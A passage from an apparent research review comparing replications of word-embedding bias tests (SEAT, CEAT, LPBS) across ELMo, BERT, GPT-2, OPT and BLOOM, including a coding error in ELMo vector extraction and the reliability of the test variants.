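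Where the original groups differed on small choices, Husse and Spitz mostly settled on one rule. When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the token vectors. They cleaned up the templates and rewrote them as one file with placeholders, so their sentences do not fully match the originals. In C9, the illness test, they added one word to each attribute list ("transitory" and "lasting") and saw little effect. They also left out the correction for multiple tests that May and colleagues had applied, because not all of the other groups used one. These choices make the variants easier to compare, but the repeat is not an exact copy of any original, so a changed score can have several causes.

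For the cosine variants, they used the base version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, partly because earlier studies had found more significant results with it. That choice makes sense for comparing detection methods, but it raises the chance of finding bias.

They ran only one of the three original race tests, C3, and expected its results to carry over to C4 and C5. Tan and Celis had already published scores that make this doubtful. With word vectors from BERT base, they found 0.93 on C3 and −0.25 on C5, although both tests compare European American and African American names on pleasantness.

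The table shows each published score, followed by the repeated one.

| Variant and test | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-SEAT, C1 (flowers and insects) | 0.42 → 1.18 | 0.30 → 0.93 | – |
| s-SEAT, C3 (race) | −0.38 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.68 | – |
| s-SEAT, C6 (gender and career) | −0.38 → 1.38 | −0.34 → 1.05 | – |
| s-SEAT, C9 (illness) | 0.18 → 0.55 | −0.39 → −0.06 | – |
| w-SEAT, C1 (flowers and insects) | 0.01 → 1.24 | 1.00 → 1.08 | −0.11 → 0.74 |
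| w-SEAT, C3 | −0.02 → 0.58 | 0.93 → 0.81 | 0.63 → 1.24 |
| w-SEAT, C6 | −0.10 → 1.41 | 0.67 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.12 |
| w-SEAT, C9 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.77 → −0.90 |
| w-SEAT, Occ (gender and occupation) | −0.27 → 1.21 | 0.98 → 1.03 | 0.27 → 0.15 |
| CEAT, C1 | 1.35 → 1.32 | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.10 |
| CEAT, C3 | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.31 → 0.20 | 0.09 → 0.25 |
| CEAT, C6 | 1.31 → 1.43 | 0.41 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.03 |
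| CEAT, C9 | 1.01 → 1.04 | 0.40 → 0.02 | −0.21 → −0.06 |
| CEAT, I1 (race and gender) | 1.25 → 1.03 | 0.98 → 0.54 | −0.19 → 0.48 |
| CEAT, I2 (the same, without shared stereotypes) | 1.27 → 1.11 | 1.00 → 0.51 | −0.14 → 0.30 |

Husse and Spitz describe the changes in words but do not average them. The averages below were calculated for this report from their scores, using the size of each change regardless of its direction.

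| Variant | Model | Mean absolute change | Scores that kept their sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-SEAT | ELMo | 0.91 | 2 of 4 |
| s-SEAT | BERT | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |
| w-SEAT | ELMo | 0.99 | 2 of 5 |
| w-SEAT | BERT | 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
| w-SEAT | GPT-2 | 0.70 | 3 of 5 |
| CEAT | ELMo | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| CEAT | BERT | 0.26 | 6 of 6 |
| CEAT | GPT-2 | 0.31 | 4 of 6 |

An average change of 0.9 can turn no effect into a large one. The changes were about 0.1 only for w-SEAT on BERT and CEAT on ELMo.

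### The ELMo error

The largest changes have a known cause. Husse and Spitz found a mistake in the code that May and colleagues had used to get vectors from ELMo. It works like this:

1. The ELMo software has a function that takes a sentence as a list of separate words, such as "This", "is", "an", "orchid".
2. The s-SEAT code gave it the whole sentence as a single string of text.
3. When a Python program steps through a string as if it were a list, it gets one character at a time. "This is an orchid" therefore became 17 "words", namely its 14 letters and three spaces.
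4. ELMo builds its first representation of a word from the word's spelling, so it can produce a vector for "o" or "r" as readily as for "orchid". The program ran and returned numbers of the right shape.
5. The code combined these character vectors into a sentence vector and calculated d from the result.

A notebook by Potts that introduces ELMo loads the same software and a tool that splits text into words, the step the s-SEAT code lacked.

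The error caused the sentence vectors to contain information about letter sequences and very little about words. Correcting it changed the gender and career effect (C6) from −0.38 to 1.38.

Tan and Celis built w-SEAT on the same code, and their results have the same problem. Their ELMo scores for whole sentences on C3 and C6 are both −0.38, as in the earlier paper. Many of their word-level ELMo scores are close to zero, and on their five tests of race and gender combined, all are between −0.02 and 0.07. One possible reason is that the code used the tested word's position in the sentence to look up a character instead of a word. In "This is Shanice", the name is the third word, but the third character is the "i" in "This". If the code read that character's vector, it was comparing nearly the same vector for every name. Neither paper describes the lookup in enough detail to confirm this.

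Both groups noticed that ELMo behaved oddly and looked for reasons in the model. May and colleagues concluded that ELMo represents similar words in very different ways. Tan and Celis suggested that ELMo may lose a name's stereotypical associations when it builds an unfamiliar name from its characters. The coding error makes both explanations unnecessary, although the odd p-values that May and colleagues reported for BERT and GPT remain.

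The correction also changes which model looks more biased. In the published w-SEAT results for C6, BERT scored 0.67 and ELMo −0.10. In the repeat, BERT scored 0.47 and ELMo 1.41. All eight ELMo tests were significant under each of the three cosine variants, compared with only 8 percent of Tan and Celis's ELMo tests.

The corrected scores have good independent support. Before anyone reported the error, Guo and Caliskan's CEAT study had used natural sentences and found a score of 1.31 for C6 in ELMo, close to the repeated scores of 1.38 for s-SEAT, 1.41 for w-SEAT and 1.43 for CEAT. But the correction covers only the eight tests that Husse and Spitz ran, which do not include the double-bind tests or the test of the "angry Black woman" stereotype, on which ELMo's published score is 0.52.

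### BERT's sentence vectors

BERT's s-SEAT scores changed by 0.75 on average, almost as much as ELMo's, even though the ELMo error cannot have affected BERT. Husse and Spitz call these results "slightly diverging" and suggest the revised templates and a different version of the model as likely causes.

May and colleagues report BERT-large in their main text, while the repeat uses BERT-base. But the published scores that Husse and Spitz list for BERT do not match that main text. Those scores may come from the full results table that Husse and Spitz obtained on request, which also covers other versions of BERT. Tan and Celis also ran the sentence test on both sizes, so there are five sets of scores for what should be much the same measurement.

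| Source of the scores | BERT version | C3 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues, main text | Large | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Published scores as listed by Husse and Spitz | Unclear | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Tan and Celis | Large | 1.04 | −0.57 |
| Tan and Celis | Base | 0.73 | −0.74 |
| Husse and Spitz, repeat | Base | 0.68 | 1.05 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Two groups took the same vector from BERT-base, the top-layer vector of the [CLS] token that precedes the sentence. Their scores are close on race (0.73 and 0.68) but differ by 1.79 on gender and career, with opposite signs. The two sets of BERT-large scores also disagree, although Tan and Celis reused the earlier group's code.

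The templates are a more likely explanation. The w-SEAT scores for BERT work as a rough control because they come from the same model and revised templates, and they changed by only 0.11. Whatever changed the s-SEAT scores therefore affected the sentence vector but barely affected the word vector. A vector that summarises a whole sentence is more likely to change when the filler words do. If the new templates are the cause, small changes in supposedly meaningless sentences can reverse a gender effect. Nobody has tested this directly by running the old and new templates through the same code.

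Husse and Spitz attribute differences in significance to the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which they left out. The method sorts all the p-values and holds the smallest to the strictest threshold. It cannot explain the differences on C3 and C6, because May and colleagues found neither test significant in BERT even before correcting.

### GPT-2 under w-SEAT

For GPT-2, Husse and Spitz acknowledge that their w-SEAT scores "diverge greatly" from the published ones. They can attribute the difference only to the templates or the model version. The version is an unlikely cause, since both groups used the smallest GPT-2 from the Hugging Face library. The templates could be the cause, but the same template revisions barely changed BERT's word vectors.

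The two papers also differ in how they treat words split into several tokens. Tan and Celis write that they used the first token's vector, but Husse and Spitz describe w-SEAT as using the last. When Husse and Spitz use the first token, the average gap on GPT-2 falls from 0.70 to about 0.50, so this choice explains only part of the gap.

The sentence scores make it less likely that the problem comes from how the code picks out the tested word. Tan and Celis also tested GPT-2 with sentence vectors, which don't require finding that word. On C9 they got 0.74 with sentence vectors and 0.77 with word vectors, while the repeat gave −0.90 for both. C9 accounts for almost half of the total w-SEAT gap on GPT-2. It is an unreliable test because it has only six target words on each side, but the average change on the other four tests is still 0.46.

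C1 matters more because it checks whether the test works. Its score rose from −0.11 in the published results to 0.74 in the repeat, which is significant. The published scores gave a reason to distrust every w-SEAT result for GPT-2, because the test did not separate flowers from insects. The repeat removes that objection, but the change is unexplained, so it is hard to know which set of scores to believe.

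### CEAT

Husse and Spitz report that their CEAT scores differ "only marginally" from the originals and attribute the small variations to random sampling of Reddit comments. They note one exception, the change of sign on I1 and I2 in GPT-2. Their description fits ELMo but not BERT, where I1 fell from 0.98 to 0.54, I2 from 1.00 to 0.51 and C9 from 0.40 to 0.02.

Random variation in the draws is a weak explanation for changes of this size, because Guo and Caliskan's effect sizes hardly moved even with a tenth as many draws. It also doesn't easily explain why the two largest changes in each of the three models are on the same tests, I1 and I2. These tests contain compound attributes, and Husse and Spitz used "fried-chicken" where the original had shortened it to "chicken". They give this as the reason for the reversed signs in GPT-2. It could also have contributed to the drop in BERT, though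 most of BERT's gap on the two tests disappears if one reads only the last token of each split word.

The gap also depends on which of Guo and Caliskan's two runs the repeat is compared with. The scores listed by Husse and Spitz appear to come from the second, in which every model received the same sentences. For C6 in BERT, the two runs gave 0.92 and 0.41, and the repeat gave 0.35. Over the six tests in the table, the two original runs on BERT differ by 0.27 on average, about as much as the repeat differs from the second run. CEAT reproduces the sign of BERT's effects well, but a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two BERT scores means little.

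### LPBS and its word lists

The original study of LPBS, a method that uses BERT's word probabilities, replaced the long target lists with a few common words. Husse and Spitz ran LPBS with these short lists, with the long lists cut down to words in BERT's vocabulary, and with the full long lists. For LPBS they used the original study's version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, so their LPBS and cosine scores come from different BERT models. Asterisks mark significance at 0.01.

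| Test | Published, short list | Repeat, short list | Repeat, in vocabulary | Repeat, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: flowers and insects | 0.87* | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| C3: race | 0.89* | 0.91* | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| C6: gender and career | 1.12* | 0.54 | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| C9: illness | – | −0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Occ: gender and occupation | – | 0.99* | 0.92* | 0.95* |

Of the three published effects, only race replicates on the short lists, and it is not significant on the longer ones. The gender and career effect is weaker with words such as "he" and "women", but it replicates at an effect size of 1.00 with the sixteen original names.

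Part of the change on C1 comes from the form of the attribute words. A comment in the original code recommends turning attribute nouns into adjectives to make the test sentences more grammatical, as in "The spider is lovable" instead of "The spider is love". Husse and Spitz followed this advice and dropped words that had no suitable adjective, but the published scores used the nouns. Restoring the nouns raises C1 from 0.41 to 0.63 and makes it significant.

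Restoring the nouns did not make C6 significant on the short list. Husse and Spitz point out that the test's word sets contain fewer than eight words and represent the concepts poorly. That is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't explain the change, because the published result of 1.12 used the same short list of target words.

Limiting the target words to BERT's vocabulary removes at least a third of them from each of these tests except C6, yet the scores hardly differ between the cut-down and full lists. This may be because the LPBS formula adds up the probabilities of all the words in a target set before taking the logarithm, so a few common words can dominate the sum. If BERT gives "fly" a probability of 0.001 and "termite" one of 0.000001 (invented figures), "fly" counts a thousand times as much. Common words such as "fly" and "rose" also have other meanings, which may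 be one reason LPBS shows so little difference between flowers and insects on the longer lists.

Husse and Spitz conclude that LPBS is unstable and depends heavily on its word sets. The low scores on C1 count heavily against the method, because with the full lists it fails to detect the one undisputed association. The effects for gender and occupation are stronger evidence, since they stay between 0.92 and 0.99 on all three lists.

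### Do the results become more alike?

Husse and Spitz conclude from the repeat that the literature contained more errors than people had realised, but that the conflicting results "homogenize" once one accounts for those errors. If so, the variants should agree better in the repeat than in the original papers.

For each test, a model's spread is the highest score from any cosine variant minus the lowest. The table shows the average spread over C1, C3, C6 and C9, the tests that all three original studies share. It uses only variants with a published score for the model, which leaves two variants for GPT-2.

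| Model | Variants | Spread in the published scores | Spread in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | s-SEAT, w-SEAT, CEAT | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| BERT | s-SEAT, w-SEAT, CEAT | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | w-SEAT, CEAT | 0.47 | 0.64 |

For ELMo the claim holds. The variants had disagreed badly, and they agree closely now that the code reads words.

BERT's scores also moved closer together, but Husse and Spitz did not identify an error in the BERT code, so correcting errors cannot be the reason. A simpler explanation is that one team ran all three variants, with the same BERT version and the same rule for split words. The s-SEAT and w-SEAT variants also share the revised templates. Shared choices like these can bring scores together without making any of them more accurate. The remaining spread of 0.55 is still larger than many of the effects.

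For GPT-2, w-SEAT and CEAT differ more than they did in the published results. On C3, w-SEAT gives a race effect of 1.24 and CEAT gives 0.25, compared with published scores of 0.63 and 0.09.

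## Which biases appear in all five models

None of the seven social biases that Husse and Spitz looked for appears in all five models under all three cosine variants. C1, the link between flowers and pleasant words, is the only effect that is positive in all fifteen combinations of model and variant, and in some it is very weak.

The table gives all 120 scores from their repeat. s-SEAT compares the vectors of whole template sentences, w-SEAT takes the vector of the tested word in those sentences, and CEAT takes the vector of the word in Reddit comments. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.01 level. Negative scores can get an asterisk only under CEAT, whose two-sided test also marks very small effects.

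| Test | Variant | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: flowers and insects | s-SEAT | 1.18* | 0.93* | 0.54* | 1.37* | 0.68* |
| | w-SEAT | 1.24* | 1.08* | 0.74* | 1.26* | 0.16 |
| | CEAT | 1.32* | 0.72* | 0.10* | 0.70* | 0.08* |
| C6: gender and career | s-SEAT | 1.38* | 1.05* | 0.10 | 1.29* | 0.09 |
| | w-SEAT | 1.41* | 0.47* | 0.12 | 1.00* | −0.02 |
| | CEAT | 1.43* | 0.35* | 0.03* | 0.26* | 0.00 |
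| Occ: gender and occupation | s-SEAT | 1.39* | 0.48* | 0.05 | 1.29* | −0.29 |
| | w-SEAT | 1.21* | 1.03* | 0.15 | 0.88* | −0.09 |
| | CEAT | 1.22* | 0.40* | −0.02* | 0.35* | 0.00 |
| C3: race | s-SEAT | 0.37* | 0.68* | 0.38* | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| | w-SEAT | 0.58* | 0.81* | 1.24* | −0.21 | 0.25* |
| | CEAT | 0.46* | 0.20* | 0.25* | 0.21* | −0.04* |
| I1: race and gender combined | s-SEAT | 0.81* | −0.53 | −0.33 | 0.56* | 0.98* |
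| | w-SEAT | 0.63* | 1.49* | −0.52 | 1.16* | 0.64* |
| | CEAT | 1.03* | 0.54* | 0.48* | 0.71* | 0.21* |
| I2: combined, without shared stereotypes | s-SEAT | 1.33* | −0.54 | −0.30 | 0.94* | 0.98* |
| | w-SEAT | 1.01* | 1.38* | −0.88 | 1.06* | 0.41* |
| | CEAT | 1.11* | 0.51* | 0.30* | 0.81* | 0.16* |
| Dis: disability | s-SEAT | 0.47* | 0.26* | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| | w-SEAT | 0.87* | 0.08 | 0.77* | 0.55* | 0.50* |
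| | CEAT | 0.62* | 0.32* | 0.38* | 0.54* | 0.08* |
| C9: illness | s-SEAT | 0.55* | −0.06 | −0.90 | 1.00* | 0.72* |
| | w-SEAT | 0.73* | 0.46 | −0.90 | 1.04* | 0.31 |
| | CEAT | 1.04* | 0.02* | −0.06* | 0.28* | 0.03* |

### Test by test

**Gender.** Both gender tests divide the models in the same way. In ELMo, BERT and OPT, men's names are more strongly associated than women's names with career words and with jobs such as mechanic, and all of these scores are significant. In GPT-2 and BLOOM, none of the twelve scores is higher than 0.15.

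This agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat because the two tests use quite different words. They share no attribute words and only one woman's name, "Amy". However, seven of the eight men's names in C6 are also in Occ, so the tests are not fully independent. The size of the effect is less consistent than its presence. OPT's score on C6 falls from 1.29 under s-SEAT to 0.26 under CEAT, while ELMo's scores stay above 1.2 on both tests under all three variants.

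**Race.** C3 splits the models differently, with a positive and significant race effect in the three older models under every variant but no stable sign in OPT or BLOOM. GPT-2 looks more biased than OPT on race, though less biased on gender. It has the highest race score in the table (1.24) and almost no gender effect, while OPT has a race score near −0.2 on the template sentences and large gender effects.

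The asterisks can mislead because CEAT and s-SEAT use different significance tests, which is the only reason BLOOM's −0.04 under CEAT has one and its −0.29 under s-SEAT does not. GPT-2's positive score under CEAT is also less certain than it looks, because its sign differed between Guo and Caliskan's two runs.

The tests that combine race and gender, I1 and I2, are positive and significant in all five models under CEAT, with effect sizes from 0.16 in BLOOM to 1.11 in ELMo. This is the strongest evidence for a bias involving race or gender that all five models share, but the results from template sentences do not support it. Under s-SEAT, both tests are negative in BERT and GPT-2. In BERT, using the word's vector instead of the sentence's raises I1 from −0.53 to 1.49, a change of 2.02 on a scale from −2 to 2.

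GPT-2's scores are negative on both tests under w-SEAT as well. Its positive CEAT scores depend on averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a split word. When Husse and Spitz used only the last token, as Guo and Caliskan had done, both scores were zero to two decimal places.

**Disability.** Dis is positive in all five models under w-SEAT and CEAT, although BERT's 0.08 under w-SEAT is not significant. The word lists may explain this consistency. The discouraged phrases include "a deranged person", "an insane person" and "a deformed person", and the test compares them with negative character traits. A model that places negative words near other negative words will get a positive score whatever it associates with disability, and in that respect Dis is more like C1 than a test of prejudice.

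Scores on the illness test, C9, range from −0.90 in GPT-2 to 1.04 in ELMo and OPT. Neither extreme deserves much weight, because the test's word sets are small and poorly chosen. Husse and Spitz also tried the test with fourteen mental diagnoses, such as schizophrenia and bulimia, and fourteen physical ones, such as epilepsy and asthma. With these words, ELMo's scores fell from between 0.55 and 1.04 to slightly below zero under all three variants.

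### Model by model

The next table shows how many scores are both significant and positive, and lists each model's C1 scores next to its average over the seven social tests.

| Model | Significant and positive, of 24 | C1: s-SEAT | C1: w-SEAT | C1: CEAT | Social average: s-SEAT | Social average: w-SEAT | Social average: CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 24 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
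| OPT | 21 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| BERT | 19 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| BLOOM | 13 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The order of the three older models matches Guo and Caliskan's ranking. It holds under all three variants, which supports their ranking more strongly than their own study could, because they used only CEAT.

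The proposed explanation, that vectors which adapt more to the sentence carry less overall bias, fits the results less well. The main difficulty is OPT, a left-to-right transformer of nearly the same size as GPT-2, because its average is higher than GPT-2's under all three variants and higher than BERT's under two of them.

OPT's scores weaken the explanation but don't strictly refute it, because OPT's vectors might adapt to context much less than GPT-2's, and Husse and Spitz give no measurements of this for OPT or BLOOM. But GPT-2's scores are also low on the template sentences, where the context hardly varies. If its associations disappeared only because CEAT averages over thousands of different contexts, they should return in the templates, yet the gender associations do not.

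The averages in the table can also hide large scores that cancel out. GPT-2's seven w-SEAT scores average 0.00, but they include 1.24 for race, 0.77 for disability and three scores between −0.52 and −0.90. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar problem in a different kind of bias test, which measured ten newer models' preferences between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in English and seven other languages. The average preference was closer to neutral in the other languages, but preferences on individual items were about as strong as in English. They followed a different pattern, and more of them cancelled out.

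### What the comparison cannot separate

Because the five models differ in many ways at once, a difference between their scores rarely has a single identifiable cause. BLOOM differs most from the others. Its vocabulary covers many languages and is more than four times the size of any other model's.

Neither the amount of training text nor reading direction explains the differences in bias across these five models. Among the three older models, average bias falls as training text increases from about 9 GB for ELMo to 40 GB for GPT-2. But OPT's scores are far higher than GPT-2's, even though *A Trip Towards Fairness* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2023) puts its training text at about 850 GB. Reading direction can't explain that gap, because both models read text in the same direction.

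The comparison between OPT and GPT-2 comes closest to a controlled one, since the two models have the same general design, reading direction and main language, and are nearly the same size. They differ mostly in the content and amount of their training text and in the details of the training procedure. Either difference could produce a large gender effect in one model and not in the other, and the scores are not enough to determine which one did.

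OPT and BLOOM are harder to compare. Ranaldi and colleagues put BLOOM's training text at about 800 GB, close to OPT's total, but BLOOM's includes many languages and program code, so it contains less English. All the tests are in English. BLOOM's developers also selected their sources more deliberately. A weak association between "Amy" and "family" in BLOOM could result from that selection, from fewer English names in the training text, or from BLOOM's larger vocabulary.

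The direct way to separate these causes is to train one architecture on two different bodies of text, or two architectures on the same text. Guo and Caliskan considered this but lacked the computing resources. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2 takes about a week on 32 specialised chips.

### BLOOM and OPT on a different instrument

Ranaldi and colleagues compared OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA models using StereoSet, a collection of sentence triples that differ in one word or phrase. One triple consists of "Sometimes my grandfather can be sexist", the same sentence with "openminded" in place of "sexist", and a meaningless version with "flashlight". The score is how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 percent means no overall preference. This method is a reasonably independent check because it does not use cosines between vectors.

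The table shows the smallest and largest models tested in the OPT and BLOOM families. Husse and Spitz also used BLOOM-560M, but their OPT model had 125 million parameters, while the smallest one here has 350 million.

| Model | All items | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 58.7 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| OPT-350M | 62.8 | 66.9 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
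| BLOOM-7.1B | 62.8 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 66.8 | 69.1 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 69.3 |

At similar sizes, BLOOM scores lower than OPT in every column. It also scores lower than LLaMA, whose 7-billion-parameter version gets 65.7 on all items. This agrees with the embedding tests, where BLOOM's social average is below OPT's under all three variants.

The vector tests and StereoSet agree less well on the details. The vector tests suggested a large gender effect in OPT and almost none in BLOOM-560M. On StereoSet, however, BLOOM-560M prefers the stereotyped sentence in 64 percent of the gender items, which is its highest score in any domain and only three points below OPT-350M's. For race, OPT-350M prefers the stereotyped sentence in 62 percent of the items, while OPT-125M's race scores on vectors do not have a consistent sign. The difference in size between the two OPT models might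 account for some of this, but it cannot explain the result for BLOOM, which is the same model in both studies.

Ranaldi and colleagues attribute BLOOM's lower scores to its training text. More than 100 people helped choose the sources and tried to limit particular biases. This explanation is plausible for race and religion, but Ranaldi and colleagues concede that the selection did not work for gender.

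BLOOM's score could also be lower because it is a weaker model of English, and a model that has learned less English will have learned fewer of its stereotypes. BLOOM-560M preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for OPT-350M. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 685, about twice OPT-350M's 334, though perplexities are not strictly comparable between models that split words differently. Within the OPT and LLaMA families, the models that predicted text better tended to prefer stereotypes more, but Ranaldi and colleagues had too few models to test the trend for significance.

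The scores also rise with model size in both families, from 58.7 to 62.8 for BLOOM and from 62.8 to 66.8 for OPT. The largest BLOOM therefore has the same overall score as an OPT model one-twentieth its size. If association tests on vectors behave similarly, testing only the smallest releases, as Husse and Spitz did, would understate the bias in both families but would not necessarily change which family scores higher.

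Kumar's more recent results offer little evidence that BLOOM's low bias scores hold for BLOOM models in general. He tested BLOOMZ-7B, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions. On his English items, where 0.5 means no preference, it scored 0.534, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. That put it in the middle of the ten models, which ranged from 0.521 to 0.552. The extra training may have changed the model, and Kumar warns that his set of about 360 items cannot reliably detect differences below about 0.03.

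### Little bias, or a test that does not work?

A score near zero may mean that the model lacks the association or that the test cannot detect it, and C1 helps to distinguish the two. Under CEAT, ELMo scores 1.32 on C1, but GPT-2 scores only 0.10 and BLOOM 0.08, so the near-zero gender scores of GPT-2 and BLOOM are not evidence of fairness.

The problem extends beyond these two models. Across all five, C1 scores correlate with average scores on the seven social tests at 0.95 under CEAT, 0.86 under s-SEAT and 0.74 under w-SEAT. Five models are too few for precise estimates, and a model might show both effects strongly because it represents English well. But we would also expect these correlations if much of the difference between models came from how easily cosine similarity detects any association in them, harmless or not. In that case, ranking models by average CEAT score would mostly rank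 them by how well CEAT works on them.

Evidence from GPT-2's word probabilities supports the same conclusion. *RPAM* (2026) measures associations with a model's word probabilities instead of cosines. It applied the original association tests with at least eight words in each set to GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral, a newer and larger model, and found every expected association in all three. Its pleasantness scores for individual words correlated with human ratings at 0.67 in GPT-2 and at 0.70 and 0.71 in the Mistral models. GPT-2 therefore does contain information about pleasantness, and CEAT's score of 0.10 on flowers and insects looks like a measurement failure. One possible cause is that GPT-2's vectors are crowded into a narrow range of directions.

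GPT-2 and BLOOM both pass the control under s-SEAT, with scores of 0.54 and 0.68, so the control does not discredit their low scores under that variant. s-SEAT also gives BLOOM 0.98 on both I1 and I2, which shows that it can detect strong associations in that model. BLOOM's s-SEAT gender scores of 0.09 and −0.29 are therefore more informative than the zeros from CEAT. When Husse and Spitz replaced the names with words such as "man" and "woman", BLOOM still had no significant gender effect under any variant. GPT-2's result was less robust, since the same replacement raised its s-SEAT score on Occ from 0.05 to a significant 0.40.

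C1 is a weaker control for the gender tests than for the race test C3, because its pleasant and unpleasant words are nearly the same as C3's but have nothing to do with careers or occupations. A model could pass C1 and still represent "salary" or "mechanic" in a way that cosine similarity captures poorly. The gender tests would need a separate harmless control with the same attribute words, such as one comparing words for workplaces with words for rooms in a house.

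Kumar used a more direct check that would also suit association tests. He took pairs of English items that differed only in wording, raised the probability of the stereotyped sentences by a known amount, and reran the whole analysis. It detected a shift of 0.06 in 94 percent of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19 percent. For association tests, one could move the vectors for men's names slightly towards those for the career words and find the smallest shift that each variant detects in each model. Researchers could then report how large a bias a near-zero score rules out.

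He also shows that a coding mistake can easily look like an absence of bias. When he deliberately put two common labelling errors back into his analysis, the models' preference for stereotypes in English disappeared and no difference between languages was reliable. As with the ELMo error, no warning appeared.

For gender in BLOOM, the evidence from vectors and from probabilities conflicts even after these checks. The sentence vectors pass the control and show no gender effect, but the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 64 percent of StereoSet's gender items. The association tests therefore support only the conclusion that cosine similarity does not reveal this stereotype in BLOOM-560M's vectors, and the model may still have learned it.

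## Which test variants agree across models and with each other

A difference between two models means little if the test gives erratic results. In psychometrics, the study of measuring traits that can't be observed directly, researchers ask whether a measure is reliable (gives consistent results) and valid (measures what it is supposed to measure). Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that tests of language models need the same scrutiny.

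A variant of the association test counts as stable here if it meets three conditions. Its score for a given bias has the same sign in every model, its scores within a model follow the same pattern as those of other variants, and it detects the harmless link between flowers and pleasantness (C1). The conditions must be applied together because sign agreement alone is not enough to judge a test. A broken test that always returned 0.5 would have the same sign in every model, and a good test could give different signs if the models had different associations.

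### Signs across the five models

Husse and Spitz ran each cosine variant on both template sentences and Reddit comments, rather than only on the kind its inventors had chosen. This gives six combinations of variant and sentence type, each with eight tests on five models. They do not count how often the signs of the scores agree, but the count can be worked out from their published scores.

| Variant | Sentences | Tests positive in all five models, of 8 | Positive scores, of 40 | Tests at 0.2 or more in all five models | Models with C1 at 0.2 or more |
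|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-SEAT | Templates | 2 (C1, C6) | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| s-SEAT | Reddit | 2 (C1, Dis) | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| w-SEAT | Templates | 2 (C1, Dis) | 34 | 0 | 4 |
| w-SEAT | Reddit | 6 (all but C3 and C9) | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| CEAT | Templates | 3 (C1, C6, Dis) | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| CEAT | Reddit | 4 (C1, Dis, I1, I2) | 35 | 1 | 3 |

CEAT with Reddit comments would have a fifth test if BLOOM's score on C6 (gender and career) were not 0.00.

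The best combination is w-SEAT (which uses the tested word's vector) with Reddit comments, a pairing none of the original studies used. Only two of its 40 scores are negative, BLOOM's on race (−0.18) and GPT-2's on illness (−0.25).

Its six-to-two lead over w-SEAT with templates is less solid than it appears. With templates, each of the six failing tests fails because of only one model. Two of the four tests gained by switching to Reddit comments depend on tiny changes in BLOOM's scores, from −0.02 to 0.02 on C6 and from −0.09 to 0.03 on Occ (gender and occupation). The other two come from larger reversals in GPT-2, whose score rises from −0.52 to 0.67 on I1 (race and gender combined) and from −0.88 to 0.20 on I2.

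With w-SEAT and Reddit comments, only Dis, I1 and I2 score at least 0.2 in every model, which is still a low threshold. The gender tests drop out because GPT-2 and BLOOM score between 0.02 and 0.08 on them. The Dis word list could produce a positive score without any prejudice.

Statistical significance does not help separate these small scores from noise. BLOOM's score of 0.03 on Occ is significant at the 0.01 level, but a different set of names could reverse it. Husse and Spitz used 1,000 comments per word for w-SEAT, so the 26 names on each side become up to 26,000 sentences. If the permutation test counts these sentences as independent, as it does with templates, the standard error of d is about √(2 / 26,000), or 0.009, and a score of 0.03 is more than three standard errors from zero.

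s-SEAT, which compares the vectors of whole sentences, has the opposite weakness. With templates, it is the only combination that scores at least 0.5 on C1 in all five models, so it clearly detects something in each of them. Yet 11 of its 40 scores are negative, more than for either word-level variant. No combination does well on both the control and the social tests.

### Correlations within each model

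Two variants can give scores with the same signs but rank a model's biases differently. Husse and Spitz therefore correlated the variants' scores over the eight tests, separately for each model. A correlation of 1 means that two variants' scores rise and fall together exactly. The first three rows of the table show their correlations, which use templates for both SEAT variants and Reddit comments for CEAT. The last two rows, calculated from their scores, compare w-SEAT and CEAT on the same kind of sentence.

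| Pair | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-SEAT and w-SEAT | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| s-SEAT and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| w-SEAT and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| w-SEAT and CEAT, both on Reddit | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| w-SEAT and CEAT, both on templates | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

w-SEAT and CEAT are the only pair with a positive correlation in all five models, though in GPT-2 it is almost zero. Most of their disagreement comes from the sentences. When both variants use Reddit comments, the correlation in GPT-2 rises from 0.08 to 0.76, and it rises in the other four models too. How the variants combine the sentences therefore matters less than the choice between templates and comments. ELMo on templates is an exception. CEAT roughly halves its two gender scores there, and Husse and Spitz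 do not explain why.

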